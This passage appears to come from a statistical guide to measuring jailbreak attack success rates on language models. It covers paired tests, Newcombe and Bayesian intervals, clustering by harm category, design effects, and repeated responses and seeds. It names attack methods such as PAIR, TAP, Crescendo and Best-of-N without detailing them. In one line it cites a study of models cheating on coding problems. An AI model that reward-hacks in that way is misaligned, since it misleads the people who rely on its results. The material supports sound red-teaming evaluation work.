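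Those intervals rely on the normal approximation and fail when successes are rare. If neither model breaks on any of 100 requests, every difference is zero and the interval has no width. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, objected that the standard method performs inadequately and can give limits outside the possible range. His alternative builds the interval from the Wilson limits for each model. Let p_A and p_B be the observed rates, l and u the lower and upper Wilson limits, and φ the correlation between the two models' outcomes:

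Lower limit = (p_A − p_B) − √[(p_A − l_A)² + (u_B − p_B)² − 2φ(p_A − l_A)(u_B − p_B)]

Upper limit = (p_A − p_B) + √[(u_A − p_A)² + (p_B − l_B)² − 2φ(u_A − p_A)(p_B − l_B)]

The correlation comes from the two-by-two table. With a for requests that break both models and d for requests that break neither,

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

and φ = 0 if any of the four sums is zero. The structure is the same as in the paired standard error, with the distance to the relevant Wilson limit in place of 1.96 standard errors.

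| Results (invented) | Normal approximation | Newcombe |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 28 of 200, high agreement | 1.3 to 10.7 points | 1.3 to 10.9 |
| 40 and 28 of 200, low agreement | −0.8 to 12.8 | −0.8 to 12.8 |
| 5 and 0 of 100 | 0.7 to 9.3 | 0.3 to 11.2 |
| 0 and 0 of 100 | 0 to 0 | −3.7 to 3.7 |

With 200 requests and rates like these, the methods barely differ, but the difference matters for the well-defended models in the last two rows. For the result of 5 against 0, Newcombe's interval excludes zero while McNemar's exact p-value is 0.0625, so a test and an interval can disagree near the threshold. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* reports both for each comparison.

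Setting φ to zero gives an interval for two separate samples, which is −1.4 to 13.4 points in the running example. Bonett and Price's quicker paired method adds one request to each of the two discordant counts and two to n, then applies the normal formula. With high agreement, it gives an interval of 1.1 to 10.8 points.

Statisticians disagree about which paired interval is best. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Erdoğan and Gülhan, 2016) reviews simulation studies with different recommendations. Newcombe's simulations favored his own score-based method. Several other studies found that the normal approximation performed poorly in small samples, but one recommended the normal approximation along with two alternatives. When Erdoğan and Gülhan applied the methods to real data from 122 patients, the results were similar. The results differed more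 with 28 patients.

### Bayesian intervals and how they compare

The simplest Bayesian comparison gives each model's rate a uniform prior, draws thousands of values from each posterior and subtracts model B's draws from model A's. The middle 95% of the differences is the 95% credible interval. The share of draws in which A's rate is higher is the probability that A is easier to break, which is about 94% for 40 against 28. This method ignores the pairing, so it gives the same answer whether the two models' results agree often or rarely.

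Bowyer and colleagues also built a paired version. In it, each item has two correlated, normally distributed scores, one per model, and a score above zero counts as a success. The two success rates have uniform priors, and the prior for the correlation favors positive values. The method draws 10,000 combinations of the two rates and the correlation, weights each by how well it predicts the four counts in the two-by-two table, and resamples using those weights.

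They tested these methods in simulations with 3 to 100 items. For two independent samples, the normal interval contained the true difference far less often than it should have in small samples, while the Bayesian interval contained it about as often as it should have at every size. For paired data, all the non-Bayesian methods produced intervals that missed the true difference much too often in small samples. They recommend the paired Bayesian interval, with the unpaired one as an easier substitute.

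As in their single-model tests, they drew the simulated data from the distributions that the Bayesian method assumes. When they changed those distributions, the Bayesian interval's coverage still approached its target at least as fast as the normal interval's. They also ran tests with fixed true rates that differed by 0, 3 or 8 points. With no gap, the paired normal and Bayesian intervals had very similar coverage. The Bayesian interval's advantage appeared as the gap grew, so it is more useful for estimating how far apart two models are than for avoiding false alarms when they are equal.

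Their results are less informative about Newcombe's method. They mention that his interval for independent samples is better than the normal-approximation interval, but do not pursue it because it is harder to implement and missing from standard libraries.

### Software

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that takes a table of outcomes per item and compares two models in one function call. The library offers McNemar's test, a bootstrap test and a permutation test, which randomly flips the sign of each item's difference between the models. On 0/1 outcomes, this amounts to tossing a coin for each request on which the models' outcomes differ, so the permutation test reproduces McNemar's exact p-value, apart from simulation error. The library also has unpaired versions for models tested on different items.

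Two of its choices matter for small comparisons. Its McNemar test is exact below 25 discordant pairs and uses the continuity-corrected approximation above that, which are the two versions Fagerland and colleagues advise against. And it reports a bootstrap interval for the gap, which has zero width when no request is discordant. A mid-p value needs only a spreadsheet. For the 18–6 split, the Excel formula is

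=2\*BINOM.DIST(6,24,0.5,TRUE)-BINOM.DIST(6,24,0.5,FALSE)

The Python library bayes_evals, by Bowyer and colleagues, implements their Bayesian methods. HiBayES, a Bayesian tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also compares two models. The R package ratesci computes Newcombe-type paired intervals, but by default it builds them from Jeffreys limits instead of Wilson limits. Its documentation recommends Newcombe's correction to φ, which slightly widens the interval for high agreement, to 1.1–11.0 points.

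## Requests that resemble one another

The intervals and tests above treat each request as an independent draw, but requests in real sets come in groups, called clusters, whose outcomes tend to agree. A developer may have trained a model much more against requests about chemical weapons than against requests for defamation, so most chemical weapons requests fail and most defamation requests succeed. Requests from one template share most of their wording, and if that wording triggers a refusal, it does so for all of them. Paraphrases of a request also share its goal. Once a few outcomes from a cluster are known, another request from it adds less information than a request from a new cluster would.

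Templates make it easy to build very large prompt sets. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) expanded 200 HarmBench requests into 216,486 prompts in 60 languages, most of them harmful. They replaced the harmful phrases with slots, translated the resulting templates and refilled the slots. If the harmful prompts were independent, an ASR of 50% would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.2 percentage points. But they were built from only 200 requests, and a sample of 200 independent prompts would give ±6.9 points. The true margin is somewhere between the two, depending on how strongly results agree among prompts built from the same request.

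### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two requests in the same cluster. At 0, the clusters make no difference. At 1, all the requests in a cluster succeed or fail together. For n requests in clusters of size m,

Var(ASR) = [p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The second bracket is the design effect, which arises because the variance of a sum includes the covariances between its terms. Each request contributes its own variance, p(1 − p), plus a covariance of ρp(1 − p) with each of the m − 1 others in its cluster. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent requests that would be equally informative.

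With ρ = 0.1, this gives:

| Requests | Clusters | Design effect | Effective sample size | Half-width at 50%, if independent | Half-width at 50%, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 of 10 | 1.9 | 53 | 9.8 points | 13.5 points |
| 200 | 10 of 20 | 2.9 | 69 | 6.9 | 11.8 |
| 1,000 | 10 of 100 | 10.9 | 92 | 3.1 | 10.2 |
| 500 | 50 of 10 | 1.9 | 263 | 4.4 | 6.0 |

Adding new clusters helps much more than enlarging existing ones. Doubling the set from 100 to 200 requests within the same ten clusters adds only 16 effective requests. A cluster of any size counts for at most 1/ρ independent observations, a limit that *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies to repeated ratings by a language model. At ρ = 0.1, ten categories count for at most 100 independent requests, and Neuwinger's 200 original requests count for at most 2,000, which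 would give a half-width of 2.2 points.

If clusters differ in size, m should be the sum of the squared sizes divided by n, which is larger than the plain average.

### Clustered standard errors

An analyst who has the outcome of every request doesn't need to guess ρ. The clustered standard error estimates the effect of the agreement directly from the data. With s for an outcome, s̄ for the overall rate, i for requests and c for clusters, it is

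SE = (1/n) √( Σ_c [ Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) ]² )

The calculation subtracts the overall rate from each outcome, totals these deviations within each cluster, squares each total and sums the squares. If outcomes in a cluster agree, their deviations add up instead of canceling. Miller's formula for nearly the same quantity adds the products of all pairs of deviations within each cluster to the ordinary squared standard error.

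In an invented example, an attack succeeds on 40 of 100 requests. The requests fall into ten categories of ten, with 7, 7, 6, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 successes. At the overall rate, each category would have 4 successes, so the deviations are 3, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, −1, −2, −3 and −3, and their squares sum to 46. The clustered standard error is √46/100, or 6.8 points, compared with 4.9 from the ordinary formula. The clustered variance is 1.9 times as large as the ordinary one, which corresponds to ρ of about 0.1.

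Miller measured the ratio of clustered to ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests:

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 text passages | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 math problems, each in ten languages | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 text passages | 1.10 |

All three are capability tests, so the ratios may not carry over to harmful requests, but they show how much the ratio can vary between tests. MGSM is the closest of the three to a set of paraphrases, because each of its clusters consists of translations of one problem. Its clusters imply a ρ of about 0.28.

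### How strongly outcomes on harmful requests agree

There appears to be no published intraclass correlation for the harm categories of AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench or StrongREJECT. A value of 0.1 is a convention for examples, and Kaur also uses it in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* without having measured the correlation.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest measurement, from about 20,800 attacks on five open models in three risk domains (autonomy, physical and psychological harm). Its mixed model, a regression with random shifts for each group, let the log-odds of success vary by domain, instruction template and target model. The variance between domains was 0.046. The usual conversion divides this variance by the sum of itself and π²/3, the variance of the logistic distribution, which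 gives a correlation just over 0.01. With a correlation that low, clustering would add little uncertainty for a set of ten categories with ten requests each. But a variance estimated from only three domains is very rough. By the textbook formula for three values, the true variance could be anywhere from a quarter of the estimate to about forty times the estimate.

Other studies have measured agreement among outcomes on the same prompt or problem, across models or repeated runs:

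- *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports a variance between prompts that converts to a correlation of about 0.5 for attack success.
- *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) found 0.26 for whether models cheat on a given coding problem.
- *RefusalBench* (2026) reports 0.022 for refusals of biology prompts, although its variance on the log-odds scale would convert to 0.11.

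The design effect uses the correlation between outcomes coded as 0 or 1. Correlations on the log-odds scale tend to be higher, especially when success rates are near 0 or 100%. Close paraphrases probably behave more like repeats of one prompt than like different prompts in one category, so their ρ could be well above 0.1.

Outcomes for prompts from the same template are only partly correlated. When Neuwinger and colleagues filled each template in several ways, templates that elicited unsafe answers with only some of their fills produced 60 to 100% of all unsafe answers. Scoring one fill per template would have missed roughly half of the templates that elicited an unsafe answer with at least one fill. Extra fills are therefore worth running, though each adds less information than a new request.

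### Strata or clusters

Whether to cluster by harm category depends on the claim. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) ask in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* why economists cluster by state but not by gender. One justification they give for clustering is that the population contains clusters that the sample doesn't. A survey of ten villages out of a thousand would have had different results with another ten villages, whereas an ordinary survey includes men and women every time.

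Whether harm categories are strata or clusters depends on the claim being made. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a set of 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories drawn from the usage policies of large AI companies. If the claim is about those 16 categories, the set covers all of them, and they are strata, meaning fixed parts of the population that each have their own sample. If the claim is about harmful requests in general, the categories are clusters, because another team would have chosen different ones.

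For strata, only the variation within categories counts. With G categories of m requests, equal weights and a success rate of p_c in category c,

SE = (1/G) √( Σ_c p_c(1 − p_c)/(m − 1) )

(Other weights would define a different estimand.) The invented result of 40 out of 100 then has three possible intervals:

| Treatment of categories | Claim | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Requests in general, if all 100 are independent draws | 4.9 points | 30.4 to 49.6% |
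| Strata | These ten categories | 4.6 | 30.9 to 49.1% |
| Clusters | A wider range of harms | 7.1 | 23.8 to 56.2% |

The last row includes corrections for the small number of clusters, which are explained in the section on seven or ten clusters. The ordinary formula slightly overstates the uncertainty of a claim about the listed categories, which does no harm, but it greatly understates the uncertainty of a claim about harmful requests in general.

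The data can't show which row is right, because all three rows come from the same 100 outcomes. In *When should we adjust standard errors for clustering?*, lecture slides on an earlier draft by Abadie and colleagues, Heim warns that inspecting the data is not enough to decide whether to adjust for clustering, and that the decision should not depend on whether the adjustment changes the results.

Researchers treat harm categories as either strata or clusters. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) includes harm category as a fixed factor in its model of attack success, and so treats the categories as strata. Feffer and colleagues treat their three risk domains as random draws. Templates and paraphrase families are nearly always clusters, since researchers rarely want a conclusion limited to the templates that one team wrote. If a set has paraphrase families inside fixed categories, the analysis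 should cluster by family within each category.

*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) combines the two approaches. It resamples the 60 test items and the search runs within each family of attackers, but keeps the three families fixed. Its intervals therefore account for variation across runs and items, but not for how results might differ with a fourth kind of attacker.

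Abadie and colleagues also justify clustering when treatment assignment is correlated within clusters. This happens when researchers test one defense on some categories of request and a rival defense on others, or use a single attack string for a whole category, but not when both models face every request.

### Clusters in a paired comparison

A paired test uses the difference between the two models' outcomes on each request, so the correlation that matters is between these differences, not between the outcomes. Miller's clustered version applies the formula above to the differences. If both models are easy to break on a category of requests, the category's effect largely cancels in the subtraction, and the differences may be nearly independent.

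This doesn't always happen. Suppose both models' outcomes have the same variance and the same ρ. Let r be the correlation between the two models' outcomes on the same request, and r_c the correlation between their underlying rates across categories. The variance of a difference is proportional to 1 − r, and the part due to categories is proportional to ρ(1 − r_c), so

ρ of the differences = ρ(1 − r_c)/(1 − r)

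This is smaller than ρ only if the models agree more about categories than about single requests. Take the earlier example with high agreement, in which the attack broke A on 40 of 200 requests and B on 28, with r = 0.59. Suppose now that the requests fall into ten categories of twenty with ρ = 0.1:

| Agreement about categories (r_c) | ρ of the differences | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
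|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters ignored | 0 | 2.4 points | 2.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 2.9 | 2.06 |
| 0.59 | 0.10 | 4.1 | 1.46 |
| 0 | 0.24 | 5.7 | 1.05 |

Two versions of one model may well be weak in the same categories, but models from developers with different policies may be weak in different ones. In that case, clustering adds more uncertainty to the difference between their success rates than to either rate. If the claim covers only the ten listed categories, they are strata and the ordinary paired test is adequate.

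### Seven or ten clusters

The clustered formula is reliable only when there are many clusters, even if there are many requests. A standard error estimated from JailbreakBench's ten categories or HarmBench's seven subjects is noisy and, on average, too small.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions in the same small datasets as in their other tests, and neither the ordinary nor the clustered normal interval achieved its stated coverage. The test was severe because ρ averaged about 0.6; it was set to 1/(1 + d), with d drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Requests within a harm category are probably less correlated than that, but estimating a variance from a handful of clusters is a problem at any ρ.

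The simplest correction multiplies the standard error by √(G/(G − 1)), where G is the number of clusters, and replaces 1.96 with the value from a t-distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. That value is 2.26 for ten clusters and 2.45 for seven. Together, the two changes widen the interval by 22% with ten clusters and 35% with seven. In the paired example, even the gap of 2.06 standard errors is no longer significant.

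The wild cluster bootstrap fits the model under the assumption of no effect, then repeatedly flips the signs of all the residuals in randomly chosen clusters and recomputes the test statistic. The p-value is the share of these statistics at least as extreme as the observed one. In a paired comparison of two models, this means flipping the signs of all the differences in a category together. With seven clusters there are only 128 sign patterns, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/128, or 0.016. With five clusters, no result can be significant at the 0.05 level, as with five discordant requests in McNemar's exact test.

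*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) used this method for a regression with 22 clusters, noting that simulation studies typically advise a correction below 30. Each cluster held the paraphrases, model runs and language versions of a single task. The p-value rose from 0.0002 to 0.0018, which didn't change the conclusion, but a ninefold increase would matter for a p-value of 0.02. According to *Refined Cluster Robust Inference* (2026), the method loses its theoretical advantage in accuracy when errors are skewed, and the paper's own alternative controlled false alarms better in some simulations with skewed errors. Attack results on well-defended models are often skewed, with no successes in most categories and several in one.

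A hierarchical Bayesian model treats the categories' rates as draws from a common distribution:

log-odds(p_c) = μ + u_c, with u_c ~ Normal(0, τ²)

A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates the overall level μ, the spread τ and every category's rate together. It pulls extreme category estimates towards the average, and its interval for the overall rate reflects the uncertainty about τ. With only seven categories, the prior for τ strongly influences the result, so analysts should report how the result changes under another reasonable prior. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides software for such models.

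*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with ordinary intervals and two kinds of bootstrap, on question-answering and agent benchmarks. Methods that ignored the grouping gave biased estimates. On the agent benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those of a bootstrap over clusters. The paper promotes HiBayES, so an independent comparison on attack data would be useful. NIST, the US standards agency, also found that mixed models estimate uncertainty more efficiently when well specified, but require more assumptions about the data.

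### Resampling whole clusters

Several recent safety studies handle clusters with a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole clusters instead of single outcomes. In *MemForm*, several queries can come from one benchmark case, so each of the 10,000 resamples draws whole cases with all their queries. Making more queries from the same cases therefore can't shrink the interval indefinitely.

*Beyond Detection* (2026), a study of models that defend against AI-written social engineering, adapts the method to comparisons between models. It has 20 families of scenarios and uses the same 10,000 draws of families for every model. Subtracting one model's rate from another's within each draw gives a paired interval for the difference that also accounts for the similarity of scenarios within a family.

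The bootstrap doesn't solve the problem of few clusters. With three clusters of equal size, a resample has a 1 in 27 chance (3.7%) of drawing the lowest one three times. This exceeds 2.5%, so the 95% interval runs from the lowest cluster's rate to the highest. For a symmetric distribution, such an interval contains the center only 75% of the time. *Commutator Memory* (2026) had three clusters per comparison and does not treat its intervals as formal 95% inference for this reason. If all clusters have the same rate, the interval has zero width, which *Cortex* (2026) warns is not evidence of zero uncertainty. Even 20 clusters can be too few to settle a borderline result. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a p-value of 0.050 for refusals became 0.062 under a cluster bootstrap.

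A paper may account for clustering in one column of a table but not in the next. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested defenses on 516 conversations that apply five kinds of attack to the same AdvBench requests, about five per request. They resampled requests to get the interval for their overall safety average, but their Wilson intervals for single benchmarks treat the conversations as independent. For an undefended Llama model, the reported AdvBench half-width is 4.3 points. If the correlation ρ between outcomes for the same request were 0.3, the half-width would be about 6.4 points. Many papers make no adjustment. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defenses, makes none but does state that its tests treat prompts as independent.

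### Few or no successes

If no attack succeeds, every deviation is zero, and so is the clustered standard error. For this case, Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each cluster's rate is drawn from a Beta distribution and ρ determines how much the rates vary. Suppose 100 attacks, ten in each of ten categories, all fail. With ρ = 0.1, the upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval is 5.2%, compared with 3.6% if the requests were independent. Putting the effective sample size of 53 into the Clopper-Pearson formula would give 6.8%, but Kaur advises against this because the formula requires a whole number of independent trials.

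Developers seldom publish enough information to make such a correction. Kaur gives the example of the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 held-out prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, so each prompt is a small cluster. For one of the four prompts, about half of the model's responses were harmful, which Kaur reads as a verbal description of intraclass correlation. Readers can use the card's figures to calculate an interval of 0.33 to 3.09% for the share of prompts. They can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience, because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found none that reported how strongly outcomes depended on one another.

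## Sampled responses and repeated attack runs

Repeated tries at the same request also form a cluster, so they add less information than tries at different requests. How much less depends on the source of the variation in attack success rate (ASR).

### Three parts of the variance

An attack run turns a request into a finished attack prompt, and the target model then samples a response to that prompt. Let q be the probability that a finished prompt draws a response judged harmful, and p the average of q over all the runs the attack could make on a request. If each request gets one run and one response, and P is the overall rate, a single outcome has variance

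P(1 − P) = V_requests + V_runs + V_responses

V_requests is the variance of p between requests. V_runs is the variance of q between runs on the same request, averaged over requests. V_responses is q(1 − q), also averaged over requests, and includes any randomness in the judge. Miller's two-part split combines V_runs and V_responses.

With n requests, R runs on each request and K responses to each finished prompt,

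Var(ASR) = V_requests/n + V_runs/(nR) + V_responses/(nRK)

Averaging K responses divides only the last term by K, because all K responses answer the same prompt. Each new attack run produces a new prompt and new responses, so adding runs reduces the last two terms. Only adding new requests reduces all three terms.

The formula assumes a separate attack run for each request. When all requests share one attack string, the result depends on how well that string happens to work, and only testing more strings reduces this source of error. If the success rates of such strings have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a test of one string has a standard error of at least 5 points, however many requests it uses.

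### Five responses per request

Suppose an attack uses a fixed template, so that V_runs is zero, and its chance of success varies between requests with a Beta(0.2, 0.8) distribution (invented data). The average chance is 20%. About 59% of requests have a chance below 10%, and about 4% have a chance above 90%. V_requests and V_responses are both 0.08. With 200 requests, the standard errors in percentage points are:

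| Responses per request | Claim about requests in general | Claim about these 200 requests | All responses treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Sampling five responses per request reduces the standard error from 2.8 to 2.2 points, but more responses cannot reduce it below 2.0. The last column shows the pooling error, which Miller warns against. Treating 1,000 responses as 1,000 independent outcomes gives a standard error of √(0.16/1,000), or 1.3 points, and a 95% interval based on it would contain the true rate only about 74% of the time. For a claim about these 200 requests alone, a standard error of 1.3 points is too large.

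The remedy is to average the responses for each request, then divide the standard deviation of the 200 averages by √200 to get the standard error. This is the same as clustering by request. The correlation between responses to one request is 0.5 here, so the 1,000 responses give about as much precision as one response to each of 333 independent requests.

Repeats help more when outcomes on each request are less predictable. In Miller's example, the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and response noise makes up two-thirds of the variance. Two responses per question cut the total variance by a third, four by a half and six by five-ninths. Extra responses do little to reduce the total variance once V_responses/K is small compared with V_requests.

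Repeats are also more useful in a paired comparison, because pairing leaves the luck of the responses in place. If both models have the distribution above, the standard error of the difference depends on how strongly their chances of success are correlated across the 200 requests:

| Correlation between the models' chances | One response each | Five responses each | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
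| 0 | 4.0 points | 3.1 points | 2.8 points |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

### Measuring the split

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang calls the variation between answers to one question prediction noise and the variation between questions data noise. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, the prediction noise in a paired difference was usually larger than the data noise at temperatures of 0.7 to 1. On MATH500, a mathematics test that each model answered about 1,000 times per question, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half the standard error from prediction noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, the smallest significant difference was 11 points for an unpaired test with one answer per problem. Pairing the models' results by problem or averaging over answers to each problem reduced it to 8 points, and doing both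 reduced it to between 2 and 4 points.

Wang also found that question-level success rates roughly follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the model's average score. The invented Beta(0.2, 0.8) has this form. In any such distribution, differences between questions and differences between repeated answers to the same question contribute equally to one model's variance, so averaging over repeated answers can reduce that model's standard error by at most 29%.

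All of these results come from tests of correctness. If two models refuse different requests, more of the variation between requests would remain in the difference between their attack success rates, and repeated runs would help less. Checking this requires several responses per request from both models.

A common mistake when estimating the split is to run the whole evaluation a few times and report the standard deviation of the totals as the uncertainty. This leaves out the choice of requests, and in the invented example it would give 2.0 points instead of 2.8. A few totals also give a poor estimate of prediction noise itself. In a simulation of 100 questions with five answers each, Wang's estimate from the five totals had about 500 times the variance of an estimate from question-level results.

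The other mistake is to take the variance of the observed request averages as V_requests. With few responses, those averages still contain response noise. If p̂ is the share of successes among the K responses to a request, the corrected estimate is

V_requests ≈ variance of p̂ − average of p̂(1 − p̂)/(K − 1)

With five responses in the invented example, the correction gives an average of 0.096 − 0.016 = 0.08. On MATH500 with five answers per question, omitting the correction left a 70% error in the paired data noise, even with 2,000 resampled questions. A mixed model can also estimate the components. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend this approach for NIST in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*.

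### Why temperature zero is a different question

Evaluators often set the temperature to zero to remove response noise. Miller advises against this unless they want to study the model at that temperature.

The argument's example is a true/false test with one-word answers, where the model's chance of being right at temperature 1 is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero the model always gives the likelier answer, so every chance becomes either 0 or 1. This removes response noise but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. With one answer per question, the total variance was already 1/4, so lowering the temperature doesn't reduce it, and averaging several answers per question no longer can either. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. In a second example, where the chances run from one-third to 1, the average rises from 67%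 to 75%.

The same rounding would change the invented attack result. Only about 17% of requests have a success chance above 50%, so the ASR would drop from 20% to 17%. Its standard error would be 2.6 points, compared with 2.2 for five responses at the normal temperature. A request that breaks one time in ten would count as safe, although some users at the normal temperature would get the harmful response. (Real responses are many words long, and the likeliest opening need not lead to the likelier outcome, so the rate could move in either direction.)

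Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, tested the effect of temperature on a comparison of two search strategies for answering questions. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero cut disagreement between repeated answers from 14.3% to 3.4%, but the standard error of the comparison barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.38 points on their accuracy score. Wang saw a similar pattern on a coding test, where most of the noise was data noise at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

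### Served models still vary

Even at temperature zero, the same prompt can give different text. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes this to rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits. If two candidate words are nearly tied, a change in the last digit can change which one the model picks. Fast software chooses the order according to how many requests it processes together, which depends on how busy the provider is. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, in a passage Willison (2025) quotes, gives this as the main reason hosted models vary.

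Responses to repeated prompts vary more for some models than for others. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent each of 20 harmless prompts ten times to two hosted Anthropic models at temperature zero. The exact-match rate between runs was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

However, different text rarely means a different label. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared three small models' responses to the same prompts under different batch conditions. Automated scoring suggested that 0.51% of safety labels had changed, but a manual review of 63 candidate changes confirmed only 17, which lowers the estimate to about 0.16%. When Kadadekar reran 55 of the cases that had changed, 22 changed again with standard software and none changed with software whose results do not depend on batch size. Across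 15 models, the rate of changes ranged from 0% to 2.39%.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which reprints an appendix from JailbreakBench, estimates that querying some models remotely changes the ASR of a whole evaluation by at most 1 to 3 percentage points. That is small compared with the sampling error from 100 requests, but it could erase a 2-point gap between models tested on a fixed list of requests.

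### One response against the majority label

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how consistently models refuse the same harmful request. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, sent without any attack. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge labeled all 70,080 responses as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of requests received more than one label.

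In the study's best-known result, a single response matched the majority label 92.5% of the time. That figure is for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and pools all four temperatures. With the temperature fixed and the majority taken over five seeds, agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1. These figures somewhat overstate agreement, because the response being tested is also one of the five that determine the majority.

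Larsen concludes that single-response tests are unreliable and recommends at least three responses per request, or more at high temperatures. This is good advice for deciding whether a particular request is safe, but it matters less for an ASR. In the invented example, a single response differs from a request's more likely outcome 11% of the time, yet the ASR from single responses is right on average. A majority vote over many responses would give an ASR of 17% instead of 20%, because it counts every request that succeeds less than half the time as a refusal. An ASR that uses extra responses should therefore average them instead of taking a majority vote.

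Part of the instability comes from the three-label scale. On average, 24.9% of requests changed label. With only two labels, 17.8% change if partial answers count as compliance and 11.4% if they count as refusals. Copyright requests were the least stable. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed. Response noise may therefore be larger on versions of HarmBench that include copyright requests.

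Even at temperature zero, 5 to 12% of requests changed label across five repeats, far more than in Kadadekar's review. Five repeats give more chances for a change than a single comparison does, and the judge sometimes labeled identical responses differently. With Qwen 2.5, this happened for 9 of the 154 requests whose five responses were identical.

### Five seeds on ten requests

Monteuuis and colleagues measured variation with attacks, in the paper called *The Great Pretender*. They ran four randomized attacks (Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo) against five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two judge models and five attack seeds. They then varied one setting at a time:

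| Setting | Largest change in ASR |
|---|---|
| Attack seed | 20 points in most configurations, 50 for Best-of-N with the larger judge |
| Target model's temperature when testing finished prompts, 0 to 1 | 18 points |
| Judge's temperature when testing finished prompts, 0 to 1 | 54 points |
| Harmful verdicts required in a row, 1 to 10 | 24 points |
| The same requirement during the attack's own search, 1 to 10 | 30 points |

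They interpret the fourth row as a bias in ordinary testing, which needs only one harmful verdict. But a stricter rule measures something else. A response that the judge calls harmful 90% of the time will pass ten checks in a row only 35% of the time, so the rate would fall even if the single verdicts were right on average. (Counting a success if any of several attempts works changes the estimand in the opposite direction.)

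Monteuuis and colleagues advise that papers need not report seeds for qualitative comparisons, since the configurations kept the same order across seeds. For absolute rates, they suggest averaging over at least three seeds. Their seed experiment used only ten requests, so each request moved the ASR by 10 points. Five runs on ten requests from the invented example would typically spread over about 20 points through independent chance variation alone. Even the 50-point spread would occur about a quarter of the time if the attack on each request had an independent 50% chance of succeeding in each run.

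The experiment therefore can't show how much seeds matter in a test of normal size. With 100 requests, the typical spread in the invented example would shrink to about 7 points if chance affects each request independently, but it would shrink less if one seed makes an attack stronger on many requests at once. The stable order is reassuring for attacks that are far apart, but a 7-point spread could reverse a 5-point gap between two models. Papers should report the number of seeds in any case, because readers otherwise can't tell whether a rate is one run, an average or the best of five. With 100 requests in the same example, the best of five runs would be about 3 points above the average. The advice that papers need not report target temperature is similarly weak, given changes of up to 18 points.

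Their Wilson intervals treat all request-seed pairs as independent outcomes. The stated count of 1,000 prompts is also doubtful, because the data come from a subset of JailbreakBench, which has only 100 different harmful requests. With all 100 requests and five seeds, pooling gives an interval half-width of 4.4 points at a 50% success rate, but the half-width should be about 7.5 points if outcomes on the same request have a correlation of 0.5. For the ten-request experiment, the half-widths are 13 and 22 points.

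### Dividing a budget

In two direct comparisons, broad coverage was a better use of a fixed budget than repetition. Ning and colleagues tested three designs that each used about 34 million tokens:

| Questions | Search runs per question | Answers per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 points |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

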